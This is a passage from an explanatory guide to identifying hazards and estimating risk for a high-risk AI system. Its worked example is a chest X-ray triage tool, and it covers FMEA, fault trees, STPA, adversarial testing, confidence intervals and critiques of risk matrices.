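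Teams should probably make their own list before opening the catalogue. In an experiment reported in *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks to Support Ideation* (2026), teams that started from risks supplied by practitioners tended to stay with familiar ones. They listed 15.6 risks on average, compared with 21.1 for teams helped by simulated stakeholders, and the whole difference was in knock-on effects.

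Incident reports are useful because they describe events that really happened. The AI Incident Database collects public reports of harm involving AI, and medical regulators publish reports about devices. The X-ray team should look beyond other X-ray software, since any hospital alert that competes for staff attention poses similar risks. The main weakness of these reports is that they cover only harm that somebody noticed and traced to its source. When a patient deteriorates in a busy emergency department, few people will check where the scan was in the queue.

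There is little evidence yet on how much past incidents help people assess risks. *RiskLens* (2026) asked 21 people with some AI experience to think aloud while assessing a product's risks, first unaided and then with past incidents to consult. Because everyone saw the incidents second, the study cannot separate their effect from the effect of taking a second look.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

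The remaining engineering methods start from the system itself. In *failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA), the team lists the parts of a system, or the steps of a process, and what each is supposed to do. It then works out how each could fail, what the effects would be, what could cause the failure and how anyone would notice. Teams usually then give each failure mode several scores and rank the failure modes by the product of those scores.

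Four prompts help with the search for failure modes. A part can stop doing its job, do it only partly, do too much of it, or do something unintended. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, sorted failures in this way when they analysed an image generator. Part of an FMEA for the X-ray tool might look like this:

| Part and its job | Failure mode | Effect | Possible cause | How anyone would notice |
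|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image intake: accepts scans from listed machines | Drops a scan without showing "not checked" | Staff believe the tool has checked it | A machine's new software changes the file format | Compare the number of scans taken with the number checked |
| Model: recognises a collapsed lung | Misses it when the patient lies flat | The scan waits in the ordinary queue | Few such images in the training data | Compare flags with radiologists' reports |
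| Model: ignores healthy lungs | Flags far too many scans | Urgent scans wait behind false alarms | The provider set the threshold too low | Track the share of flags that radiologists reject |
| Queue link: moves the flagged scan forward | Moves another patient's scan | The urgent patient waits | Two scans carry the same number | Check patient identity at both ends |

The problems in the first and last rows are unrelated to the model's accuracy, and a team that looked only at test results would have missed both.

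Khlaaf considers FMEA unsuitable for AI. The method comes from hardware, where parts fail at random and engineers know roughly how often, but software fails systematically, with the same flaw producing the same error whenever the conditions recur. This objection seems stronger against FMEA's scores than against its search for failures, since the table can include systematic flaws such as the tool's trouble with patients who lie flat. Khlaaf's other objection is harder to answer. FMEA considers one part at a time, so it is little help in finding harm that arises from interactions between parts that all work.

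A large model also can't be taken apart like a pump. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues interviewed 30 practitioners at six companies for *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), and one researcher explained that a model's functions have no clear boundaries inside it. The FMEA therefore treats the model as a single part, and the team has to test it to find its failure modes.

### Fault trees

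A *fault tree* runs in the opposite direction. The team starts with one harm, the "top event", and works backwards through its possible causes. At each branch, the team decides whether all the conditions below are necessary (an AND gate) or any one is enough (an OR gate). Here is a small tree for the X-ray tool.

- Top event: a patient with a collapsed lung suffers harm because an unflagged scan waited too long. This takes **all** of the following:
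  - The scan has no flag, for **any** of these reasons:
    - the model missed the collapsed lung;
    - the tool could not process the image;
    - the flag never reached the queue software.
  - The ordinary queue takes longer than the patient can safely wait.
  - Nobody asks for an urgent reading, for **either** of these reasons:
    - the patient has few symptoms at first;
    - staff take the missing flag as reassurance.

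Three reasons for the missing flag, one slow queue and two reasons for silence give 3 × 1 × 2 = 6 combinations that lead to the harm. Engineers call these the *minimal cut sets*. All six include the slow queue, so a guaranteed maximum waiting time would block all of them, while a better model would affect only two.

The tree also shows that the bedside check is a weaker safeguard than it appears. When the model misses a collapsed lung, the absence of a flag also reassures the staff, so a single error helps to satisfy two of the three conditions. Treating those two conditions as independent would therefore underestimate the risk.

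A fault tree starts from a harm someone has already identified, so it can't help find one that nobody has thought of. Jackson and colleagues add that classical methods like this assume engineers can specify most failures in advance, which suits a reactor better than a large language model in open-ended use. The X-ray tool is closer to the reactor because it has one task and one kind of output.

### Guide words

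Engineers developed the *hazard and operability study* (HAZOP) in the 1960s. A team combines each step of a process with a fixed list of guide words, such as "more", "less" and "reverse". In a chemical plant, this leads the team to consider too much pressure, too little coolant or a flow in the wrong direction.

A version for computer systems, SHARD, has five guide words. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) adapts them to a robot that supports patients with limited upper-body strength during breast X-rays. The table applies the same words to one step of the chest X-ray tool's work, checking a scan and moving it forward if necessary.

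| Guide word | Meaning | What it suggests for the X-ray tool |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The action does not happen | An urgent scan keeps its place |
| Commission | The action happens without reason | A healthy patient's scan moves ahead of an urgent one |
| Early | It happens too soon | The tool marks an examination as checked after the first image, before a clearer second one arrives |
| Late | It happens too late | The flag appears after the radiologist has opened the evening's list, which does not refresh |
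| Value | The content is wrong | The flag lands on another patient's scan |

"Early" and "late" are useful here because the FMEA had produced neither of those hazards. The words do not suit every step. Stefanakos and colleagues left them out for purely logical decisions, where they found that a late answer is the same as a missing or wrong one. The results also depend on the workflow diagram. If the diagram shows both images arriving together, but radiographers in real hospitals send the second an hour later, the team will probably overlook the problem.

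### STPA and hazards without a failure

Suppose the tool correctly flags two collapsed lungs, both in stable patients who already have chest drains. A patient behind them in the queue has an X-ray showing air under the diaphragm, a sign of a perforated bowel, which the tool does not check for. The radiologist reads the flagged scans first, as the hospital has asked. The patient with the perforated bowel then waits too long, even though every part of the system worked as intended.

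*System-theoretic process analysis* (STPA) is meant for hazards like this one. The engineer Nancy Leveson developed it on the view that safety depends on how people, software and organisations control one another, and that inadequate control can cause accidents even when nothing is broken. It has four steps.

1. The team writes down the losses it wants to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. A loss can be anything that somebody affected values, such as a patient's life, privacy or fair treatment.
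2. It draws a control diagram. Managers set staffing and reading rules, the tool orders the queue, and the radiologist chooses which scan to open. Arrows pointing down stand for instructions, and arrows pointing up for the feedback that comes back.
3. For each instruction, it considers four ways in which it could be unsafe: nobody gives it, somebody gives it when it does harm, it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or it lasts too long or stops too soon. "The tool moves a scan forward while a more urgent patient waits" belongs to the second group.
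4. It looks for explanations. Often the person in control lacks feedback or has a mistaken picture of the system.

The fourth step reveals another hazard for the X-ray tool. If the monthly report includes how quickly radiologists read flagged scans but not how long unflagged scans wait, managers may see excellent figures while delays grow for patients whose scans weren't flagged.

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, adapted STPA to AI and tried it on three systems. One was a Dutch model that warns doctors of blood poisoning in premature babies. It is meant only to support the doctor's decision, but if the hospital makes its use compulsory, it can in effect control what the doctor does. The researchers therefore recommend basing the diagram on how people actually use the system. They also found hazards that ordinary STPA does not usually consider, in which a model changes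 faster than the safeguards around it. For example, an update that lets the X-ray tool recognise much smaller collapses would be an improvement in the laboratory, but it could fill the front of the queue with patients in no immediate danger.

### Adversarial testing

In adversarial testing, or *red teaming*, people deliberately try to make the system fail. Testers of the X-ray tool could start with rotated images, infants' scans and damaged files. They could then check whether the model relies on chest drains. Many archive images of collapsed lungs show a drain because treatment had already begun, so the model may have learned to recognise the tube. Testers can digitally remove the drains and see whether the flags disappear. If they do, the tool has been flagging mainly patients who are already receiving care.

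The staff belong in the test as well. In an exercise with an invented patient, the team can put an urgent scan in the queue without a flag and see whether anyone asks for it to be read.

A team that hires security specialists should tell them what to look for. Khlaaf distinguishes security work, which protects a system from its surroundings, from safety work, which keeps the system from harming those surroundings. A tester who spends a week failing to break into the queue software has learned nothing about patients lying flat. The provider should also record what the testers tried, because "no serious problems found" could follow a month of attacks or one afternoon of them. Outsiders can rarely tell which, because confidentiality agreements generally hide red-teaming practices, according to a review cited in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović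 and Quercia, 2026).

### Asking the people affected

Some hazards are obvious to the people who work with a system or live with its results, but to hardly anyone else. The X-ray team could learn of two such hazards from hospital staff but not from the software's design documents. A radiographer would probably warn them about skin folds, which can look like the edge of a collapsed lung when a frail patient is lying in bed. A night nurse might mention that some patients go home before anyone reads their scans.

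The team behind the mammography robot met representatives of the Spinal Injuries Association, a British charity, before it began its hazard analysis. Because of these meetings, the team included comfort checks and points at which patients could report a problem. In the 2022 interviews by Rismani and colleagues, practitioners worried about who was "in the room" when a company decided what counted as a risk. A product manager added that involving outside experts takes time, because the team has to find them and explain the product to them.

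Group discussion does not always bring out everyone's ideas. Govers and colleagues note that in open brainstorming, people forget ideas while they wait to speak and keep others to themselves for fear of being judged. Asking everyone to write for ten minutes first avoids some of this. In empathy mapping, one of the exercises they tested, a group describes what a particular person sees, hears, says, does, thinks and feels. For the nurse at three in the morning, the group might write that she *sees* no flag, *hears* nothing from radiology and *thinks* the scan must be fine.

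### Which method to choose

| Method | What it needs | What it tends to miss | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist or question bank | A few hours, and evidence for the answers | Anything its writers did not foresee | At the start, or alone for a simple system such as the library's chatbot |
| Risk catalogue | A clear description of the use | Hazards peculiar to the setting | After the team's own search, to look for gaps |
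| Incident reports | Similar products or tasks with a history | Harm that nobody noticed or traced | When older relatives of the system are in use |
| FMEA | A list of parts or steps, and the people who know them | Interactions between parts that work | When the design is fairly settled |
| Fault tree | A harm that the team has already named | Harms that nobody has named | When one outcome is grave enough to study closely |
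| Guide words | An accurate step-by-step workflow | Causes outside the workflow, such as staffing | When timing and handovers matter |
| STPA | A view of the whole organisation, and some training | Technical detail below the level of the diagram | When people act on the system's output |
| Adversarial testing | A working version and skilled testers | Slow effects, and harm from correct output | Before release and after major changes |
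| Consultation | Access to the right people, and time | Rare technical faults | Early, while the design can still change |

For the X-ray tool, a reasonable choice would be to apply FMEA to the software and STPA to the hospital around it, and to talk with night staff and patients. A catalogue can then be a final check. A fault tree is worth the effort for the harm that matters most, a collapsed lung that is read late.

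### What happened when researchers tried the methods

The clearest comparison of these methods involves safety-critical software without AI. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) divided 21 students into three groups. Each group used fault trees, FMEA and STPA once each across three systems (a train-door controller, an anti-lock brake and an aircraft collision-warning system) and wrote down the resulting safety requirements.

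| | Fault tree | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all requirements found | 23% | 33% | 44% |
| Share of the types of requirement found | 30% | 60% | 70% |
| Average time | 88 minutes | 94 minutes | 116 minutes |

The first row probably shows only which method produced the longest lists. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call it recall, which would mean that every method missed more than half of what the three found together. But the shares add up to 100 per cent, which can happen only if no two methods found the same requirement or if the researchers counted repeated ones each time. The second explanation is more likely. The second row is more useful. Even STPA missed three in ten of the types of requirement that the three methods found together, which is a good argument for using more than one method. The participants were students with little experience of safety analysis, so specialists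 might well produce different figures.

Work on applying FMEA and STPA to machine learning began by collecting practitioners' opinions. The 30 practitioners interviewed in 2022 liked the structure of both methods but doubted that they could ever list all the failure modes of such new technology. Several thought that FMEA gave too little attention to how people use a system. Practitioners thought STPA would be harder to introduce because it requires cooperation between teams, and they wanted evidence that it worked before trying it.

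Rismani and colleagues then tried both methods on a text-to-image product. They interviewed eight developers and evaluators, held workshops with 15 artists, and analysed three stages: preparing the training data, combining the model with its safety filters, and using the product to plan a film. Each analysis took the lead author 10 to 12 hours. Across the three stages, FMEA produced 47 failure modes and STPA produced 47 unsafe control actions.

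Both methods revealed, for example, that a filter for removing foreign-language text could also remove new English words, many of which come from marginalised groups. Only STPA revealed that the team responsible for ethical requirements might deliver them too late for the product team to use, a scheduling hazard that no test of the model would have found.

The mammography robot in the 2026 study is closer to the X-ray tool. Radiographers, roboticists, computer scientists and lawyers applied the five guide words to an eight-step procedure, and the researchers used STPA to study mistakes by radiographers and patients. Many of the hazards came from bad timing, premature actions and misread signals rather than broken components. Radiographers' errors tended to involve attention, timing or too much trust in the machine, while patients' errors often came from discomfort, misunderstanding or an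 unexpected movement. The team changed the design as a result. For example, the robot must now wait for a patient's posture to settle before continuing.

Neither study shows how many of the listed hazards would have occurred, since the image product was a simplified composite and the robot is a prototype. Asking practitioners can partly make up for this missing evidence. In the case studies for *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes* (2026), researchers asked participants whether the identified hazards were realistic and complete. The answers depended partly on local conditions and existing safeguards. A provider can likewise show its list to two or three hospitals, which will remove some entries and probably add others.

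### Signs of a poor search

A reviewer can often recognise a weak list without knowing much about the product. Here is one for the X-ray tool:

> False negatives. False positives. Data drift. Algorithmic bias. Lack of transparency. Cyberattack.

All six concerns are real, but the same list would apply equally to the CV-ranking tool, which suggests that somebody copied it from a catalogue. The list doesn't mention patients, nurses or the queue. Most of the entries are model errors, and none describes harm from a correct result. Khlaaf regards leaving out such harm as a common mistake in AI, where developers treat a system as safe if it does what they intended. Safety engineers also look for harm that a system causes when it works as intended, as when a patient with a perforated bowel waits behind two correctly flagged cases.

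The entries improve when the team specifies who is involved and where. "Lack of transparency" might become "The screen does not show where on the image the tool found the problem, so a hurried radiologist overlooks a small collapse and dismisses a correct flag." This version suggests a remedy that the team can test.

A list on which every hazard already has a solution is also suspect. The team may have started from the safeguards it had built and worked backwards to the hazards they prevent. A thorough search nearly always finds a few hazards that nobody yet knows how to handle.

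### When to stop

No method can prove that a list is complete, so the team needs a rule for when to stop, preferably one set in advance. The simplest rule is to go back to the description and confirm that the team has considered every part, every step, each group of users and affected people, and each foreseeable misuse. The team can then look at what the latest session added. If an hour with a new group of nurses produces only rewordings of existing entries, further sessions will probably add little, but the team should continue if the session reveals a new way for a patient to die.

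Two teams that look for hazards separately can roughly estimate how many there are in total, including those neither team found. If one team finds *a* hazards, the other finds *b*, and *c* are on both lists, the estimated total is *a* × *b* ÷ *c*. Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake, by catching and marking some, releasing them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

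Suppose the teams find 24 and 20 hazards in the X-ray tool. If 16 are on both lists, the estimated total is 24 × 20 ÷ 16 = 30. The teams have found 28 between them, so about two are missing. If only 8 are on both lists, the estimate is 60 and the teams have found 36, so about 24 are missing. The true total is usually higher than the estimate, because some hazards are obvious to both teams and others are obscure to both. For example, two groups of software engineers from the same company may list almost the same hazards and both miss those involving skin folds. The calculation can therefore show that a search stopped too early, but it is weak evidence that a search is complete.

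Article 9 of the EU AI Act covers "known and reasonably foreseeable" risks, so a provider does not have to anticipate every hazard. But the provider will struggle to argue that a hazard was unforeseeable if an ordinary search would have found it, for example in public incident reports describing the same problem in a similar tool.

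## Estimating how likely and how severe the harm is

To decide which hazards to deal with first, the provider's team has to estimate how likely each one is to cause harm and how severe that harm would be. Doctors and other people who see the consequences can usually grade severity. Probability is harder to estimate because tests measure how often a model makes errors, and whether an error injures anyone depends on what happens after it.

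### Two probabilities instead of one

Makers of medical devices often handle this gap by splitting the probability of harm into two parts. Their main standard, ISO 14971, follows the chain from hazard to hazardous situation to harm. *Supporting Risk Management for Medical Devices via the Riskman Ontology and Shapes* (2024) defines P1 as the probability that the hazardous situation arises, P2 as the probability that it then leads to harm, and the probability of harm as P1 × P2.

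Haimerl and Reich (2025), in *Risk-based evaluation of machine learning-based classification methods used for medical devices*, treat a missed case as a hazardous situation, and the same choice works for the X-ray tool. Suppose the provider tests the tool on 300 scans that show a collapsed lung, and it misses 15. Its *sensitivity*, the share of true cases that it catches, is 285 ÷ 300, or 95 per cent. The hospital sees 500 cases a year, so it should expect about 25 misses. If delay harms 10 per cent of the missed patients, the calculation is:

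- P1 = 25 misses ÷ 50,000 scans = 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000 scans;
- P2 = 0.1;
- P1 × P2 = 0.00005, or 1 in 20,000 scans, which is about 2.5 harmed patients a year.

The provider can measure P1 in a test, but P2 has to come from patient records or clinicians. Retraining the model lowers P1, and the waiting-time alarm lowers P2. The team must be consistent about where P1 ends and P2 begins. If P1 covers only missed scans that also wait too long, P2 must exclude the chance of that wait, or the calculation will count it twice.

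Some practitioners see no practical use in splitting probability into two factors. In the forum discussion *Probability of Occurrence* (Bills and O'Leary, 2023), O'Leary calls the split "pedagogical and not practical" and notes that it comes from an annex that imposes no requirements. He has a point when a team has no data on either factor, because guessing two numbers is no better than guessing one. When a model has test results, the split seems worth keeping, if only because it stops people from presenting an error rate as a risk.

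### What a test of 300 scans can show

Another 300 scans would probably have produced a different number of misses, perhaps 11 or 20. A *confidence interval* expresses this uncertainty. If the provider repeated the test many times and calculated a 95 per cent interval each time, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the true sensitivity. The Wilson interval is a good choice for shares close to 100 per cent. With *p* as the observed share, *n* as the number of scans and *z* = 1.96, its two ends are:

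(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For *p* = 0.95 and *n* = 300, this gives an interval of about 91.9 to 96.9 per cent. The simpler textbook formula, *p* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), can produce values above 100 per cent, and its interval has zero width when the tool makes no errors.

| | Best case | Estimate | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 96.9% | 95% | 91.9% |
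| Misses a year | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| Patients harmed a year, if P2 is 10% | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4 |

The last row understates the uncertainty because it treats the 10 per cent as exact. If doctors' estimates of P2 ranged from 5 to 20 per cent, the same 25 misses could lead to between 1.25 and 5 harmed patients. That range is wider than the one from the test, so the provider would probably learn more by following up missed patients than by testing on more scans.

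The 25 misses also cover only one branch of the fault tree. They exclude scans that the tool cannot process and flags that never reach the queue software, and a test on archive images measures neither. A test that uses only positive scans cannot measure false alarms. The hospital has 49,500 scans a year without a collapsed lung, so each percentage point in the false alarm rate sends 495 scans to the front of the queue, more than the 475 collapsed lungs that the tool correctly flags.

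### Splitting the result by group

Radiographers took 60 of the 300 test scans at the bedside, with mobile machines. The tool did much worse on these.

| Scans | Number | Missed | Sensitivity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedside | 60 | 9 | 85% | 74–92% |
| Other | 240 | 6 | 97.5% | 95–99% |
| All | 300 | 15 | 95% | 92–97% |

The tool misses a collapsed lung six times as often in bedside patients as in others, and the two intervals do not overlap, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If the hospital has the same mix of patients as the test, bedside patients make up a fifth of its cases and 15 of its 25 yearly misses. Their share of the harm may be larger still, since patients who need a bedside scan tend to be sicker. If delay harms 14 per cent of missed bedside patients and 4 per cent of other missed patients, the average is still 10 per cent, but bedside patients account for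 2.1 of the 2.5 harms a year.

The team can choose which groups to compare from the system's description, which lists the machines, postures and ages the provider says the tool is meant for. Stettinger, Weissensteiner and Khastgir (2024), in *Trustworthiness Assurance Assessment for High-Risk AI-Based Systems*, similarly propose using the operational design domain to quantify residual risks. The team should choose the groups before it sees the results. Among 20 groups, one or two will often look bad by chance, so the team should check any surprising result on new scans.

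Small groups produce wide intervals, and the bedside interval is more than three times as wide as the one for all scans. The provider can collect extra scans from a group it is worried about, as long as it corrects for the altered mix when calculating the overall figure. Haimerl and Reich likewise note that developers often balance their datasets because real cases are rare, but that the final evaluation should reflect how common the disease is among the device's intended patients.

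### When the test finds no failures

One hazard from the FMEA was that the queue link moves the wrong patient's scan. Suppose the provider tries the link 300 times and this never happens. The true failure rate could still be close to 1 per cent. At that rate, the chance of 300 successes in a row is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, which is too high to rule the rate out. In a hospital with 475 correct flags a year, a 1 per cent failure rate would leave about five urgent patients waiting while someone else's scan moved forward.

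More generally, after *n* trials without a failure, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on the failure rate is roughly 3 ÷ *n*, which is known as the *rule of three*. The 3 comes from solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Thirty flawless scans of small children would therefore still be consistent with a miss rate of nearly 10 per cent, and to show a rate below 1 in 10,000, a provider would need about 30,000 trials without a failure.

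The rule works for any count of zero. Haimerl and Reich looked for papers on medical classifiers that included risk in their performance measures. After setting aside three papers about predicting risk, they found none among the remaining 27, and they report an upper limit of 11 per cent (3 ÷ 27).

If an analyst uses the observed frequency as the estimate, an event that has never happened gets a probability of zero. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, warn that this rewards a provider for collecting little data. They call this kind of behaviour "risk hacking", meaning that a provider picks whichever interpretation of risk suits it. Reporting the upper limit removes the reward, because fewer trials make the limit higher. A Bayesian analyst instead starts with a *prior*, an initial judgement of how plausible each failure rate is, and updates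 it with the data. If every rate seemed equally plausible at first, 300 trials without a failure would give an estimate of 1 in 302. Gasiola and colleagues recommend asking for estimates under several interpretations, and an analyst can easily report both the Bayesian estimate of about 0.3 per cent and the upper limit of 1 per cent.

### Why the figures change in the hospital

A confidence interval accounts only for chance in which scans ended up in the test, not for differences between conditions in the test and in the hospital. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) lists as an open challenge how to relate probabilities measured on datasets to those in the real environment.

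Khlaaf's objection that software fails systematically is also relevant here. A miss rate still makes sense, because nobody knows which patients will come in next, but it describes a particular mix of patients and changes with that mix. With the same software, a hospital where 40 per cent of the collapsed lungs are on bedside scans would expect 200 × 15% + 300 × 2.5%, or about 37 misses a year instead of 25.

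The test data may also have been too easy. If the provider picked its 300 positive scans from radiologists' reports, the set contains no collapse that the radiologists missed, and those are probably also the hardest for the tool to find. Several scans may come from the same patient, which would make the interval too narrow because it was calculated as if the scans were independent. An update to an X-ray machine after the test can also change the images.

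Users' behaviour mainly affects P2. Suppose the ordinary queue is too slow for 40 per cent of missed patients, and nobody asks for an urgent reading for a quarter of those. Multiplying 0.4 by 0.25 gives the 10 per cent in the calculation. The quarter may be too low if the hospital took it from records that predate the tool. After a year of reliable flags, staff may assume that unflagged scans are normal and fail to ask in half of these cases. P2 would then rise to 20 per cent and the number of patients harmed each year to five, even though the tool's sensitivity is still 95 per cent. A more accurate tool could make this worse because staff may trust it more.

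A provider can check P1 locally by running the tool silently for a few weeks, so that it analyses each new scan without changing the queue. A silent trial cannot measure over-reliance, because the staff never see a flag. To assess over-reliance, the hospital has to switch the tool on for a limited period and record how long unflagged patients wait and who asks for an urgent reading.

### Scales for probability and severity

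A team with 40 hazards will not have a test result for each of them, so it usually sorts them into bands. Haimerl and Reich reproduce an example from the guidance on ISO 14971, in which harm is "frequent" at 1 in 1,000 or more, "probable" down to 1 in 10,000, "occasional" down to 1 in 100,000 and "remote" down to 1 in a million. Anything rarer is "improbable". Severity also has five levels, normally without numbers. The right-hand column below shows what the X-ray team might write.

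| Severity | Outcome of a late reading |
|---|---|
| Negligible | A stable patient waits longer, with no effect on health |
| Minor | Breathlessness or pain that passes after treatment |
| Serious | A longer hospital stay or an extra procedure |
| Critical | Permanent injury |
| Catastrophic | Death |

The names of the bands mean little without the numbers. In one of Khlaaf's examples for AI, "occasional" means a probability between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10, so the lower limit of her band is ten times the upper limit of the medical one.

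The team also has to say what the probability refers to. Gasiola and colleagues point out that the chance of harm from one interaction with an AI system can be tiny, while the chance that some interaction causes harm during the year is high. The X-ray tool is a good example:

| Probability of harm from a miss | Value | Band |
|---|---|---|
| Per scan | 1 in 20,000 | Occasional |
| Per patient with a collapsed lung | 1 in 200 | Frequent |
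| At least one harmed patient in the hospital in a year | About 92% | Frequent |

All three rows describe the same 2.5 patients, and a provider that wanted a mild rating would choose the first. The risk management plan should therefore specify the unit before anyone estimates the risk. It is also sensible to state the expected number of people harmed, which would be 250 a year if 100 similar hospitals bought the tool.

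Severity is also hard to estimate because one hazard can have several outcomes. Most late readings might lead to nothing worse than a longer hospital stay, and a few to death. Combining the probability of any harm with the severity of the worst harm exaggerates the risk, while using the typical outcome leaves out the deaths. Listing each severity level separately, with its own probability, avoids both errors. The number of people affected can also matter. In the severity scale that Khlaaf adapted from an American military standard, a consequential error affecting many people ranks above one affecting a few. Physical injury is easier to grade than violations of rights such as privacy, which often leave no visible damage.

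For some decisions the team does need numerical weights. Lowering the X-ray tool's threshold would produce fewer misses but more false alarms, so the best setting depends on how bad each error is. Haimerl and Reich calculate the *expected risk* by multiplying the probability of each error by a weight for its severity and adding the results. If one scan in 100 shows a collapsed lung, the miss rate and the false alarm rate would count equally when a miss is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm. *Normalized risk-based evaluation of machine learning–based classification models* extends the method to systems that sort cases into more than two classes.

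The weights can be fairly rough. Haimerl and Reich simulated a threshold that treated the two error types as equal. When one error really counted ten times as much as the other, the expected risk was almost three times the achievable minimum in the least favourable setting they report for that ratio. When the true ratio was no more than two to one, the expected risk was less than 12 per cent above the minimum. The team therefore needs to get the order of magnitude right, but whether it rates a miss as 150 or 200 times as bad as a false alarm will hardly change the result.

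### Risk matrices and Cox's critique

A *risk matrix* is a grid with bands of probability along one side and bands of severity along the other. Each cell has a score or a colour, often red for risks the provider must reduce, yellow for those that need a closer look and green for those it can leave alone. Organisations use risk matrices in areas ranging from road building to terrorism. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, found little research on whether the matrices improve decisions, and showed mathematically that they can make decisions worse.

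For example, if probability and severity both range from 0 to 1, an assessor can divide each range into three equal bands and multiply the band numbers.

| | Severity 0–0.33 (1) | Severity 0.33–0.67 (2) | Severity 0.67–1 (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Probability 0.67–1 (3)** | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| **Probability 0.33–0.67 (2)** | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| **Probability 0–0.33 (1)** | 1 | 2 | 3 |

A risk with a probability of 0.34 and a severity of 0.34 falls just inside the middle band on both scales and scores 4. A risk with a probability of 0.33 and a severity of 0.99 scores 3. Multiplying the actual values gives 0.12 for the first and 0.33 for the second, so the risk with the lower score is nearly three times as large.

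Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, repeats an example by Cox and his colleagues that uses a real American military risk matrix. One machine spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. The matrix rates the first risk as medium, because each spill is negligible, and the second as high, even though the first machine spills 52.5 pounds a week.

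Cox also found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, in some cases less than 10 per cent. Very different risks can share a cell. On the medical scale, "occasional" covers 0.5 to 5 harmed patients per 50,000 scans, so the X-ray provider could cut the number of patients harmed each year from 4.5 to 0.6 without changing the rating. Two users can also give the same risk opposite ratings, because choosing a band takes judgement.

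A risk matrix performs worst when the more severe risks are also the less probable ones. Cox writes that it can then be "worse than useless", because picking priorities at random would do better. According to the blog Eight to Late (2009), this pattern is quite common, since many situations combine frequent small problems with rare grave ones. The X-ray tool fits the pattern, with false alarms every day and an occasional death.

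### Multiplied failure-mode scores

The scores that many teams add to an FMEA have the same weakness, but combine three ratings instead of two. The team rates each failure mode from 1 to 10 for how often it occurs, how severe it is and how hard it is to detect, and multiplies the ratings to get the *risk priority number*. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) applies this to a model that looks for tumours in scans. It rates a missed tumour 8 for severity and 10 for difficulty of detection if doctors decide on treatment without an experienced specialist reviewing the images. The paper also questions whether multiplying the ratings is meaningful, and calls them subjective because reliable data are often missing.

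The mathematical objection, according to Krisper, is that the ratings form an *ordinal scale*. They show only order, so a severity of 8 is not twice a severity of 4. Multiplying them can therefore give very different problems the same priority number. A failure that could kill, rated 10 for severity, 6 for occurrence and 2 for detection, has a priority number of 120, and so does a trivial failure rated 2, 6 and 10.

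Krisper also questions treating a hazard as less severe because somebody can detect it. Detection reduces risk if it happens early enough for staff to prevent the harm, but then it is already part of P2, so a separate rating may count it twice. The car industry has moved away from simply multiplying the ratings. A joint American and German handbook from 2019 introduced a table of "action priorities" in which severity has the most influence and detection the least.

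### What can be said for matrices

Defenders of risk matrices value them mainly for speed and communication. According to *Safety Risk Matrices*, a guidance page from the UK Ministry of Defence, matrices quickly show the most significant issues and spare senior managers the detail about lesser ones. This is a fair argument for using a matrix for an initial sorting of 40 hazards, most of which will never have good data.

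Better scales also remove some of the errors. Levine (2012), in *Improving risk matrices*, recommends logarithmic axes, on which each band covers values a fixed number of times larger than the band below. The medical probability scale already works this way, with steps of ten. If each severity level is also ten times as bad as the one before, the team can add the two band numbers, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original values. Each total then covers a hundredfold range of risk, so a risk can still be almost ten times as large as one that scores a point higher. But when two totals differ by two or more, the higher total always belongs to the larger risk, provided neither risk falls in an open-ended band. The equal bands in the small matrix don't guarantee this.

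The assumption about severity is the weak point. No scale can determine whether death is ten times or a thousand times as bad as permanent injury. That is a value judgement, and people reading the coloured grid may not realise that somebody has made it.

*How People Understand Risk Matrices* describes two online randomised experiments with 2,699 participants. Matrices did not always communicate risks better than plain text, but people understood them better when the labels showed that the steps between categories were unequal. A provider that uses a matrix should therefore print "1 in 10,000" next to "occasional", or better still, the estimate itself.

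Krisper would abandon matrices and have teams estimate ranges, which a computer can combine by drawing thousands of random values from them. For the X-ray tool, the computer would draw a miss rate and a value of P2 each time and show how often the yearly harm exceeds, say, four patients. This is clearly better for hazards with data, and even a guess of "between 5 and 20 per cent" is more informative than "medium". Without data, the resulting curve can look far more certain than the guesses behind it. Cox concluded, more mildly, that people should use matrices with caution and explain the judgements built into them. It seems a reasonable compromise to use matrices for a first sort, then estimate ranges for the hazards that end up near the top or close to a boundary.

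### When nobody can give a probability

Suppose the outside supplier changes the image-recognition model without telling the provider, and the new version misses more cases. Nobody has data on how often this happens. The guidance on ISO 14971 (ISO, 2020) has a separate subclause on risks like this, whose probability cannot be estimated. ISO (2026) has since added guidance on machine learning in medical devices, but that guidance excludes large language models and generative AI, for which probabilities are probably hardest to estimate.

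Gasiola and colleagues describe a *severity-first* approach, in which assessors grade every harm by severity, set a threshold and estimate probabilities only for harms above it. They argue that the AI Act implicitly works this way, since Annex III lists uses with potentially severe effects and probability comes in only later, through the exception in Article 6(3). If a team instead started with probability and discarded every harm rarer than 1 in 10,000 scans, it would drop the missed collapsed lungs, which occur in 1 in 20,000 scans, without considering that patients could die.

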